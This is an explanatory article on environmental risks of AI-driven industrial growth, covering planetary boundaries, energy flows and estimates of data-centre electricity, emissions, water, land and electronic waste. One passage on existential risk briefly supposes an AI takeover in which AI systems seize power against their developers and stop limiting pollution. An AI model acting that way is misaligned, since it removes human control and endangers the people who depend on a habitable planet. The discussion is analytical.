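# Environmental and planetary-boundary risks from AI-driven industrial growth

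## Planetary boundaries, Earth's energy flows and the question about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips, data centres, cooling plants and the power stations that supply them, all of which require land, metals, water and energy. Some researchers also expect AI systems to direct mines, factories and robots, which could make physical production of every kind grow much faster than it ever has. Environmental risk from AI-driven industrial growth is the possibility that this expansion, in computing alone or in the whole economy, damages conditions that people depend on, such as a steady climate, clean water and fertile soil.

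Earth-system scientists measure how far human activity has already altered the planet, and energy analysts add up what data centres contribute. People who study the long-term dangers of AI ask what would happen if machines multiplied production many times over, or if humans lost control of them. Two measures help in judging both kinds of claims. Planetary boundaries cover the different kinds of possible harm, from carbon dioxide to fertiliser runoff. Energy flows, measured in watts, allow comparisons between data centres, the world economy and sunlight.

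### Nine limits on human pressure

A planetary boundary is a proposed limit on one kind of human pressure on the Earth system, beyond which the risk of large or irreversible change rises. Swedish environmental scientist Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity*. Their reference was the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly stable climate in which people developed farming and cities. They asked how far humanity could push nine processes away from that state before the danger became serious. Each process has one or two control variables, which scientists measure to judge whether people have crossed the boundary.

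For carbon dioxide, for example, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk line is 450. The air held about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and now holds 426, which is in what the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) calls the zone of increasing risk. Past the high-risk line, severe and irreversible damage becomes a strong possibility.

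The number of crossed boundaries has risen with successive assessments, from three in 2009 to four by 2015 and later six, according to *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene*. The Potsdam Institute added ocean acidification as the seventh in 2025. Over the same years, scientists widened "chemical pollution" into "novel entities", which includes plastics and radioactive waste, and extended the freshwater boundary beyond rivers to include soil moisture. Some of the rise in the count therefore reflects better or broader measurement. The institute reported that the acidification boundary had been crossed in the same edition in which it revised that boundary, after re-estimating the chemistry of seawater before industrialisation.

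The newest edition, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), came out on 21 September 2026. The Potsdam Institute's *Planetary Health Check* website (2026) again lists seven of the nine boundaries as transgressed. Four of the seven (climate, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities) are in the high-risk zone and the other three are in the zone of increasing risk, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026). The readings below come from Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), part of an interactive companion that Globaïa built with the institute. The sign before each limit shows which side is safe.

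| Boundary | Control variable | Limit | High-risk line | 2026 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | ≤ 350 | 450 | 426 |
| | Radiative forcing (human-caused change in the planet's energy balance), watts per square metre | ≤ 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Biosphere integrity | Share of natural plant growth that people take | ≤ 10% | 20% | 21% |
| | Extinctions per million species per year | ≤ 10 | 100 | about 100 |
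| Land-system change | Forest left, as share of original cover | ≥ 78% | 54% | 64% |
| Freshwater change | Land with disturbed river flow | ≤ 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | ≤ 12.4% | 50% | 22.0% |
| Biogeochemical flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | ≤ 62 | 82 | 165 |
| | Phosphorus spread on cropland, million tonnes a year | ≤ 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
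| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation (how readily shells form in surface water) | ≥ 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.85 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | none set | no figure; judged crossed |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze between hemispheres, optical depth | ≤ 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere, Dobson units | ≥ 277 | 263 | 286 |

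Some crossed boundaries are much further past their limits than others. Seawater chemistry is past its limit by about a third of one per cent, while nitrogen use is more than two and a half times its limit. Comparisons between years need even more care because, as Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) warns, each edition rescales its readings, and a value can move when only the science has changed. The 2025 edition put remaining forest at 59 per cent and the human share of plant growth at 30 per cent. The next edition's forest figure is higher by about a twentieth of the world's original forest, but that much forest did not regrow in a year. Some figures are also less settled than a table suggests. *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026), an account of the published report in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling, puts the human share of plant growth on land at about a quarter, while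 the companion puts it at 21 per cent.

At the release, Rockström said that pressure on all seven crossed boundaries was at its highest recorded level, according to Common Dreams' *‘The Diagnosis Is Unambiguous’* (2026). The annual carbon dioxide readings support his statement. However, the companion's nitrogen, phosphorus and freshwater values are the same as the previous year's, and the freshwater values in the 2025 edition describe conditions from 2010 to 2019. These unchanged values can show that pressure is high, but not that it rose last year.

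Farming causes much of the overshoot. It dominates nitrogen and phosphorus flows and water withdrawals, and it has cleared a great deal of forest. Electricity for computing mostly affects the climate and, through it, the ocean, which absorbs roughly a quarter of the carbon dioxide people emit. Chip factories and cooling systems add some demand for water and synthetic chemicals. A much larger industrial economy could add pressure on all nine boundaries, including ozone depletion, for which Globaïa lists rocket launches as an emerging pressure.

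The boundaries also affect one another. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* describes climate and biosphere integrity as the framework's two fundamental dimensions, because changes in either affect most of the other boundaries. Land and sea have absorbed about half of humanity's carbon dioxide emissions since industrialisation. Miljö & Utveckling reports from the 2026 edition that the land's uptake, excluding emissions from direct changes in land use, has stayed roughly flat since about 2000. The edition's scientists read this as a possible sign of weakening. An industry that cleared forest for mines or solar farms could therefore add to warming even if it burned no fuel.

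### What crossing a boundary means, and the dispute over thresholds

According to Globaïa, crossing a planetary boundary increases risk but "does not flip a switch", and the danger grows with the size and length of the overshoot. Scientists fear that going further could reach a tipping point, where a small additional push sets off change that reinforces itself. Melting sea ice, for example, exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. The framework's designers set the boundaries well short of suspected thresholds to leave a safety margin, but nobody knows exactly how wide that margin is, according to *Sounding the Alarm*, a review of health and environmental change.

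Staying within a global boundary does not rule out serious local harm, because a global average can hide it. Global aerosol loading is within its limit, but the haze over South Asia measures 0.32, above the proposed regional limit of 0.25. That haze is weakening monsoon rains that billions of people rely on. The gap between global and local effects matters particularly for data centres, because a cluster of them could strain one river basin without changing any number in the table.

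Critics have long doubted that some of these processes have a global threshold. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne released anywhere raises the same control variable, whereas forest clearance and extinction happen locally. A lake or a reef can shift abruptly into another state, but that doesn't mean the world's ecosystems would shift together once a certain share of forest had gone. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012) argued that six of the nine processes, including land use and biodiversity loss, have no planetary threshold of their own. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) called the biodiversity limit scientifically implausible and thought it could do harm, since governments may treat any destruction short of a published limit as safe.

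Rockström and several co-authors replied in 2018 that they had never claimed every process has a tipping point. Their 2009 work had already distinguished processes with known global thresholds from slower processes without them. They argued that losses in the slower processes still add up and make thresholds elsewhere easier to reach, as when deforestation releases carbon and reduces rainfall downwind.

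That reply seems right, but it limits what the boundaries can show. Where no threshold exists, a figure such as 78 per cent of original forest (75 per cent in the 2025 edition) reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and informed people could set it elsewhere. So the table supports a claim that pressure is high and mostly growing, but not that some known amount of further industry would make the system collapse.

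### Watts, terawatts and sunlight

Energy gives a firmer scale because physics, rather than a committee, fixes the quantities. Power is the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, and an electric kettle draws about 2,000 watts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts. Electricity statistics usually count energy over a year instead. One gigawatt of steady demand comes to about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year.

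Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface facing the Sun directly receives about 1,361 watts per square metre. The planet intercepts sunlight over a disc with Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres and an area of about 127.5 trillion square metres, so it receives about 174,000 terawatts in total. Clouds, ice, air and land reflect about 30 per cent of that back into space. The rest averages close to 240 watts per square metre over the whole globe, including the night side.

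Earth absorbs as much energy from the Sun in an hour and a half as people use in a year. People use between 600 and 650 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year, depending on how statisticians count nuclear and renewable power. That is an average of 19 to 21 terawatts, or roughly 20. Per person, it is about 2.4 kilowatts, similar to the power of a kettle running continuously.

Earth is warming because it absorbs more energy from sunlight than it radiates to space as heat. This difference, called Earth's energy imbalance, has been around one watt per square metre in recent years, or some 510 terawatts over the whole surface. Most of that heat goes into the ocean. The radiative forcing in the table is larger, at 3.1 watts per square metre, because it counts the whole human-caused change since pre-industrial times. The planet has already warmed in response and now radiates more heat, which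 has offset part of the forcing.

Human activity heats the planet in two ways. Greenhouse gases trap heat that came from the Sun, and almost all the energy people use, whether in a car engine or a computer chip, ends up as waste heat. Today's 20 terawatts of energy use, spread over the globe, amount to about 0.04 watts per square metre. The forcing amounts to nearly 1,600 terawatts, some eighty times as much. At the present size of the economy, the gases from producing energy therefore affect the global climate far more than the heat from using it, but this would not necessarily stay true of a much larger economy.

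### Existential risk and three scales of AI activity

Some writers on AI and the environment are concerned with ordinary harms, such as higher emissions or dry wells, and others with the end of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects, a usage that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work in 2002. The loss must be permanent, so a famine that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. Rule by a power that people could never remove might qualify, even if everyone survived.

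The environmental literature does not always distinguish damage to societies from threats to human survival. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026) classifies ecological collapse as a global catastrophic risk, a wider category than existential risk, but warns that crossing several Earth-system thresholds could compromise the biosphere's ability to support human life. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes planetary boundaries as an accepted way of thinking about existential risks. This goes beyond the framework, which bases its limits on the conditions in which farming and cities arose. Humans lived through ice ages before the Holocene, in small numbers and without farms. Leaving Holocene conditions could ruin present societies and still leave survivors, and none of the framework's control variables measures how much damage the species could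 survive.

AI could affect the planet on three quite different scales. The smallest is today's build-out of data centres and the chip factories and power plants that serve them. Its electricity demand, in the tens of gigawatts, is less than one per cent of the 20 terawatts that people use. Researchers can study it with meters, company accounts and satellite images, and they disagree mostly about missing data and near-term forecasts.

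Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth of physical production in which AI-directed machines build more and better machines. If the doubling time of production fell from decades to a few years, energy use could reach ten or a hundred times today's level within a working life. If humans still governed this larger economy, they would write its laws and could decide what to protect. The evidence on this scenario comes from physics, models of economic growth and the mixed record of environmental policy. The Global Challenges Foundation notes that governments have agreed on hundreds of global environmental and development targets and met only about a tenth of them.

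People could also lose control of the economy. This could happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, or through a slower process in which people make fewer and fewer of the decisions. Decision-makers ordinarily limit pollution because it harms them or the people who can vote them out. That reason might no longer apply if AI systems made the decisions, since machines need neither food nor breathable air. Nobody has observed such an economy, so the case for worrying about it rests on arguments about what goals AI systems would have and what behavior competition would reward.

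Evidence about one of these scales does not settle the others. Data centres emit a small share of the world's greenhouse gases today, but that doesn't show that an economy a hundred times larger would be safe. A town council also couldn't use a proof that such an economy must overheat the planet to decide whether to approve a server farm this year. The ozone layer is perhaps the clearest example. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying it, and it is slowly recovering, which is good evidence that people can rein in a global industrial harm while they are in charge, but much weaker evidence that such harms would be reined in if people were no longer in charge.

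## What AI data centres use and emit today

People can measure today's build-out, though less well than one might expect. A data centre is a building full of computers with its own power supply and cooling. Companies train and run AI models there, mostly on specialised chips that draw far more electricity than ordinary processors. The supply chain runs from mines to scrapyards, and different stages put pressure on different planetary boundaries.

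### Mines and chip factories

AI equipment depends on cobalt, lithium, rare earth elements and gallium, which refiners recover mainly as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Mining clears land, uses up water and pollutes rivers and soil, which adds pressure on the land-system, freshwater and novel-entities boundaries. Much of it happens in places with weak environmental oversight, according to Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues' *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), a United Nations University report. The report's calculations cover AI's electricity but not its metals. Phones, cars and power grids also use these metals, so it's hard to say how much mining AI causes.

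Chip factories need large amounts of very pure water, and some of the synthetic chemicals they use persist in the environment for a very long time. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that making data-centre hardware consumed 47 billion litres of water in 2023. That was about 8 per cent of the IEA's total for data-centre water consumption, according to de Vries-Gao's *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025). Manufacturing accounts for a smaller share of the carbon footprint of data centres than of most electronics, because servers run day and night.

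The water-technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence give a much larger figure for water. They expect demand across AI's supply chain to grow by 129 per cent by 2050, adding about 30 trillion litres a year, according to Envirotec's *UN report warns AI boom could intensify pressure on water*. That implies a starting point of about 23 trillion litres, five times the highest estimate below for the water used to supply data centres' electricity. The forecast therefore probably includes a good deal of chip making and power generation that serves other customers.

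### Electricity, and how much of it AI uses

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the figure for 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, an average of about 55 gigawatts. Demand from data centres grew by 17 per cent that year, while the world's electricity demand grew by 3 per cent, as the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It expects them to account for only about a tenth of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, less than industrial motors, air conditioning or electric vehicles.

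Nobody meters all the world's data centres. The IEA uses server shipments to work out how much computing equipment is in use, then estimates the electricity that the servers, cooling and other equipment need. De Vries-Gao points out that private research firms own much of the shipment data, so outsiders can't easily check it. Aczel and colleagues use 448 terawatt-hours for 2025, which is lower than the IEA's estimate. The difference is more than the 32 terawatt-hours that Google reported using in 2024.

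Forecasts differ far more. In the 2025 edition, the IEA's cases for 2035 ranged from about 700 terawatt-hours if companies adopt AI slowly to more than 1,700 if they adopt it fast and power supplies keep up. In the 2026 update, the IEA considers very rapid growth before 2030 less likely than before, because chips, grid connections and gas turbines are in short supply, but it allows for higher demand after that.

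All these figures cover data centres of every kind, including those that store bank records and stream films, but press accounts often attribute the whole amount to AI. Envirotec wrote that "AI-related electricity consumption" could reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, and UN India's *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* described the land footprint of all data centres as AI's. The United Nations press release, as reproduced in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), probably contributed to the mistake by linking the number to "data centres powering artificial intelligence". The report itself attributes 378 of the 945 terawatt-hours to AI, assuming that AI's share of data-centre electricity rises to 40 per cent.

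AI's present share is uncertain too. Aczel and colleagues put it at about 20 per cent in 2025, or 93 terawatt-hours. De Vries-Gao starts from the power that AI hardware draws. He had earlier estimated this at 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and projected, from the growing capacity of factories that make AI systems, that it could reach 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Over a full year, those levels of power would amount to 82 and 201 terawatt-hours. The higher figure is based on the hardware projected for the end of a year of fast growth, so it conflicts less with an annual total of 93 terawatt-hours than it seems to. Even so, given both approaches, AI could still have used well over 20 per cent.

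ChatGPT prompts account for very little of this total. Aczel and colleagues multiply an estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day by 0.42 watt-hours each and get about 383 gigawatt-hours a year, which is 0.4 per cent of their own figure for AI's energy use. Training GPT-4, a large model that OpenAI released in 2023, probably took 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours. Aczel and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy use to running models rather than training them, and the amount varies widely by task. Generating an image takes about 2.9 watt-hours, while a long, high-resolution video clip can take more than 415. Some AI also runs inside search engines and recommendation systems, where people may not know they are using it.

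### Carbon dioxide from the power supply

Power stations that burn coal and gas for data centres emit carbon dioxide, which affects the planetary boundaries for climate change and ocean acidification. Coal smoke also adds to aerosol loading, another planetary boundary. The IEA estimated that generating electricity for data centres emitted about 182 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. Aczel and colleagues estimate 189 million tonnes for 2025, based on data centres' electricity use multiplied by average global emissions per kilowatt-hour.

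The IEA's figures imply that data centres emit an average of 396 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity. To check this, de Vries-Gao added up the electricity use and emissions that eight technology companies reported and found an average of 356 grams. The American companies emitted 320 to 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, while Baidu and Tencent, the two Chinese companies, emitted 640 and 570. An average near 396 grams is therefore plausible for data centres worldwide. He applied that figure to his two estimates of AI's power use and estimated AI's 2025 emissions at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

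The low end of that range is based on the hardware in place at the start of 2025 and the high end on the hardware that might have been in place by the end, so the range is not a margin of error. If AI's power demand had risen evenly between the two, emissions for the year would have been about 56 million tonnes, slightly more than New York City's. The electricity supply adds further uncertainty, since emissions from local grids range from 170 to 460 grams per kilowatt-hour among the American sites of Apple, Google and Meta alone.

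All these estimates use each grid's average emissions, which may understate the emissions that new demand adds. Aczel and colleagues report that the owners of Clover Power Station, a coal plant in Virginia, have postponed its retirement to 2045 as demand from data centres grows. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation at data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. It projects that data centres' emissions will reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2 per cent of the power sector's. These numbers do not subtract any emissions that AI might prevent elsewhere.

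### Water and land

Water consumption means water that evaporates or otherwise becomes unavailable for reuse. Many data centres consume water directly by evaporating it to cool their servers, and almost all also consume it indirectly through the power stations that supply them. The IEA estimated that data centres consumed 560 billion litres in 2023. About two-thirds of this came from generating electricity, a quarter from cooling on site, and the rest from making hardware.

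De Vries-Gao thinks the estimate for water consumed in generating electricity is much too low. It is about one litre per kilowatt-hour, whereas Meta, the only company in his survey that reports this kind of water use, gave 3.9 litres for 2024. He matched American data centres to published water-use figures for their local grids. Apple and Meta disclose each site's electricity use, but Google discloses only each site's cooling water, so he estimated electricity use from that, assuming that all Google's sites use the same amount of cooling water per kilowatt-hour. The average across the three companies was 3.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. With that figure, the world's data centres would have consumed about 1,365 billion litres in 2023, and AI alone between 312.5 and 764.6 billion in 2025.

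Aczel and colleagues give a far higher total, 4.5 trillion litres for all data centres in 2025, of which AI accounts for more than 900 billion. This implies about ten litres per kilowatt-hour. The figure is high mainly because they use a world average. Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs and the watering of fuel crops push that average up. But nearly half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, whose grid uses roughly half as much water per kilowatt-hour as the world average, by the report's own figures. An estimate based on where data centres are would probably be lower. The IEA's much lower figure is also hard to defend. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, attributed 800 billion litres to the electricity for American data centres alone in 2023, more than twice what the IEA counted for the electricity of all the world's data centres.

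Aczel and colleagues attribute 6,900 square kilometres of land use to data centres' electricity in 2025, about 1,400 of them to AI. Most of this area is power plants, reservoirs and fuel extraction sites rather than the data centres themselves. It adds to pressure on the land-system boundary where it replaces forest, and on biosphere integrity more widely. The total is again likely to be too high, because America's grid needs only a fraction of the world-average land per kilowatt-hour.

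The report is more persuasive about the trade-offs between carbon, water and land. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 72 per cent on average, but it takes more than thirty times as much water and a hundred times as much land. Electricity in Brazil, most of it from dams, emits 77 per cent less carbon than the world average but has nearly three times the water and land footprint. Wind turbines and solar panels use very little water, so knowing that a data centre runs on renewable electricity is not enough to judge its effect on rivers.

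### Discarded hardware and the world totals

Operators replace AI servers quickly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, according to Aczel and colleagues. Careless recycling releases lead, cadmium and mercury into soil and water, which adds to the pressure on the planetary boundary for novel entities. The harm depends heavily on where the equipment ends up. A modern recycling plant can recover much of the metal, but workers at open-air sites inhale fumes from the equipment they burn.

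The table compares these estimates with world totals. The figures for all data centres include AI, and the last column gives the share for all data centres unless otherwise noted.

| Quantity | All data centres | AI alone | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2025 (terawatt-hours) | 448–485 | 93, possibly up to 201 | about 28,500 | 1.6–1.7% |
| Electricity, 2030 (terawatt-hours) | 945–950 | 378 | about 32,000 | about 3% |
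| Carbon dioxide, 2024–25 (million tonnes) | 182–189 | 33–80 | about 38,000 | 0.5% |
| Water consumed, 2023–25 (trillion litres) | 0.56–4.5 | 0.3–0.9 | about 2,000 | 0.03–0.2% |
| Land for electricity, 2025 (square kilometres) | 6,900 | 1,400 | 130 million (free of ice) | 0.005% |
| Electronic waste, 2030 (million tonnes) | no figure | up to 2.5 | about 82 | up to 3%, AI alone |

The world totals are round numbers, and estimates of global water consumption vary especially widely, partly because researchers disagree about whether to count evaporation from reservoirs. This imprecision hardly matters because the shares are so small. Even if data centres consumed several times as much water as the highest estimate, they would account for less than one per cent of the water people consume. Electronic waste is the only row in which AI alone might account for a few per cent of the world total.

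### What companies don't disclose

Companies hold most of the information needed to narrow these ranges. De Vries-Gao reviewed the environmental reporting of eleven large buyers of AI hardware. None reported AI's electricity use, emissions or water use separately, and ByteDance and CoreWeave published no environmental reports. Amazon reported the group's largest emissions from purchased electricity, before accounting for clean-power contracts, but did not report how much electricity it used.

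Google left the water consumed by power stations out of its study of its Gemini models, saying that it "does not fully control" that consumption. De Vries-Gao objects that companies don't control their electricity suppliers' emissions either, yet the main international carbon accounting standard requires companies to report them. His objection seems fair, because power stations account for the larger part of the water footprint, and a company has some control over that part through its choice of where to build.

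The same server can have very different environmental effects depending on its location. Across the American sites that de Vries-Gao examined, water consumption ranged from 0.68 to 11.98 litres per kilowatt-hour. Without a list of sites and the electricity that AI uses at each, researchers have to rely on averages. Most academic papers also leave gaps, reporting computing time or model size without converting it into energy, emissions or water, according to *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*.

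### Small shares and severe local burdens

Water use, unlike carbon dioxide emissions, mainly affects the place the water comes from. Water is heavy and expensive to move, so a surplus in one country doesn't relieve a shortage in another. The timing of water use also matters, and yearly totals don't show it. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when farms and households also need it and rivers are often low.

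Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million, according to Aczel and colleagues. They describe 2021 as a year of severe drought and say that farmers have opposed the site's water use ever since. The amount is about 0.015 per cent of the IEA's total for data centres and negligible compared with the world's water use, but it was at least four times what local people had been led to expect. Aczel and colleagues give these figures in a photo caption without a reference. The figures are better evidence of poor planning than of a shortage, because they don't show how much water any farmer went without.

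Many other data centres stand in dry regions. Xin Sun of the University of Groningen and Yanqiu Tao of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics mapped more than 11,000 data centres and found overlaps with water stress in Mediterranean Europe, South Africa and northern China. Sun argues in Vlek's *Does AI even fit within our planetary boundaries?* (2026) that the question of global limits "does not help a local community" with water restrictions or higher electricity prices. The overlap doesn't show how much water each site takes, and some sites cool with recycled water or none. Microsoft says its newest design uses no water for cooling. Sun's proposals, such as limits on freshwater withdrawals and compulsory reporting of water use, would address the sites where the overlap does cause harm.

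Electricity use can be just as concentrated. Data centres used 21 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5 per cent in 2015. That was more than all the country's urban households used. The grid operator stopped approving new connections around Dublin until 2028.

### Do data centres heat the land around them?

A 2026 preprint, *The data heat island effect*, reported that data centres also warm the land around them. A team led by Andrea Marinoni at the Arctic University of Norway compared satellite readings of land temperature from 2004 to 2024, before and after data centres opened. The land was on average 2°C warmer after a data centre began operating, and about 9°C warmer at the most extreme sites. The team reported a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some warming out to 10 kilometres, and counted more than 340 million people within that distance.

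Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about the environmental effects of data centres, objects that the satellites were measuring new buildings. The readings are of surface temperature, which is how hot the ground, a roof or a treetop would feel to the touch. Sunlit roofs and car parks are often 20°C or more hotter than grass. Each reading averages over a square roughly 500 metres across, so a building and paving that covered a tenth of the square would raise the average by 2°C even if the servers never ran and the surrounding grass got no warmer. He suggests that further out, the satellites picked up the roads, warehouses and houses that are often built in the same areas.

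Masley also checks whether waste heat could be the cause. The heat from a large data centre drawing 100 megawatts, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres (about 8 million square metres), comes to 12.5 watts per square metre. Outdoor ground loses at least 10 extra watts per square metre for each degree it warms, so keeping the land 1.5°C warmer, as the study reported at that distance, would take at least 15 watts per square metre. That is more than the data centre would supply even if all its heat went into the ground. Masley assumes that only 2 to 5 per cent does, because warm air rises and blows away, and this would warm the land by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

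The 2 to 5 per cent is Masley's own guess, and a one-gigawatt site would release ten times as much heat as a 100-megawatt one. But most data centres that opened in the study's period were much smaller than 100 megawatts, so the energy calculation is strong evidence against waste heat as the main cause. His alternative explanation, construction, is less secure, because it should have warmed the surface gradually over the months before each data centre started operating, whereas temperatures in the study jumped around the opening date. Masley can't explain this, though he suspects that the opening dates are unreliable. He points out that waste heat also fits the pattern badly, since operators usually fill a new building with servers over months or years. He also cites later measurements of the air downwind of data centres, which showed slight warming close by that faded to almost nothing a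 short distance away.

The study had no comparison group. Measuring land temperatures around new warehouses of similar size would do much to settle the dispute, because a warehouse also replaces grass with roof and tarmac but gives off very little heat.

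## Whether AI raises or lowers total emissions

Data centres emit about half a per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, but AI also changes emissions elsewhere. Software that plans delivery routes saves diesel, and a company that saves money on each delivery may make more of them. The total effect is a balance:

*change in emissions = emissions from running AI − emissions its uses avoid + emissions from extra activity it causes*

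Researchers can roughly bound the emissions from running AI using electricity statistics and company accounts. To estimate the emissions that AI's uses avoid, they have to compare the actual world with one without those uses, which nobody can observe. Emissions from the extra activity AI causes are even harder to trace, because that activity may appear years later in a different industry. Many published estimates of AI's net effect leave these emissions out.

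### What AI could save

The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives the most widely quoted estimate of savings. It projects that if companies and households widely adopted existing AI applications, carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 would be 1,400 million tonnes lower. That is about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The agency assumed that better routes and driving would make vehicles 5 to 10 per cent more efficient, and that better control of heating and cooling would save around 10 per cent of the energy used in buildings with management systems. The estimate leaves out any scientific breakthroughs that AI might produce.

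IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put data centres' own emissions at up to 500 million tonnes in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly, and the emissions saved by using AI at nearly three times as much. But the 500 million tonnes cover only electricity, not the emissions from making chips or the steel and cement for the buildings, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out.

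The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic. According to Altiorem's summary, *Green and intelligent*, they estimated that AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, while data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. Power grids that run more efficiently and take in more wind and solar energy would account for 1.8 billion tonnes of the saving, and shared transport and electric vehicles for 0.5 to 0.6 billion. The rest, between 0.9 and 3.0 billion, would come from people replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins. AI may help companies make these products cheaper or tastier, but more than half of the highest estimate still depends on shoppers choosing them.

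Nearly all of these savings depend on adoption that has not happened. The IEA's 2025 report, as quoted by illuminem, found "no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of the applications and warned that their effect in 2035 could be marginal. A year later, the agency estimated that if deployment grows, existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035. This is about 3 per cent of the energy that consumers use and about three times the electricity the agency expects data centres to use that year. But AI's energy demand was growing faster than its use to save energy, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

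Most of the AI that saves energy is also of a different kind from the AI driving data-centre construction. Şimşek, in *Information is Physical*, notes that until about 2022 "AI" usually meant systems that classify data or make predictions, and much of the research on climate benefits concerns such systems. A program that forecasts wind power or adjusts a boiler needs far less computing than a service that generates video for millions of people. A country could therefore get most of the energy savings without building most of the new data centres, and building them would not guarantee the savings.

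### Gas plants and oil wells

Some emissions from running AI will last for decades because utilities are building power stations to supply it. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants for a Meta data centre that will draw 2.3 gigawatts. Nolan (2025), in *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*, an essay in The Nation, says the plants should operate for 30 years. If gas supplied all 2.3 gigawatts continuously, at a typical 370 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the plants would emit about 7.5 million tonnes a year and 220 million over their lives. The lifetime total is more than all the world's data centres now emit in a year.

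This is an example of carbon lock-in. Before building a gas plant, a utility compares its full cost with the full cost of wind, solar power and batteries. Once the plant is built, switching it off saves only fuel and upkeep, so clean power has to be much cheaper to replace it. Owners can still run a plant for fewer hours or close it early, and a carbon price would encourage both, so Nolan's claim that once the plants exist "there's no going back" is too strong. But whoever bears the loss from an early closure has a reason to oppose it.

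Nolan also writes that data centres use electricity that is 48 per cent more carbon-intensive than the American average, but large American technology companies report figures close to that average. The lock-in argument doesn't depend on the higher figure.

AI can also help companies find and pump oil and gas. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, examines this use. It covers harms that arise when AI becomes part of farming, energy and other systems, rather than harms from the electricity and water AI itself uses. It draws on a literature review and interviews with six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste.

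The two oil and gas experts described companies using AI at every stage from exploration to refining. Both saw benefits, such as finding methane leaks, but concluded that companies mainly use AI to extract more fuel faster. One worried that AI would let the companies "remain competitive for longer", as fracking had done by opening new reserves. The same expert had seen data centre operators ask for direct gas connections, which would make the AI industry a large customer of the gas industry it helps to expand. In agriculture, an interviewee feared that farmers would overproduce as costs fell, and lose traditional skills as they came to depend on AI software.

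Schön and colleagues trace these harms to concentrated corporate power, weak regulation, market competition and secrecy, which they argue reinforce one another. They recommend requiring environmental risk assessments before companies release or widely deploy AI models. Their evidence can show how harm might arise, but not how much there is or how common it is. They present the interviews only as illustrations, and aim to describe risks rather than weigh them against benefits.

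The assessment gives no figure for the additional oil that AI has brought to market, and one interviewee said that outsiders see little more than promotional videos. That figure alone would not be enough to calculate the effect on emissions, because extra oil lowers the price and drives some higher-cost producers out of the market. Total consumption therefore rises by less than the extra supply.

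### How a saving can become an increase

Schön and colleagues call the rebound effect one of the best-supported ways AI adds to environmental harm. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described the effect in 1865, observing that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. A more efficient service costs less, so people buy more of it or spend the money they save on something else that uses energy. A rebound may cancel only part of the energy saved, although Schön and colleagues describe it as worsening the environmental impact. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price.

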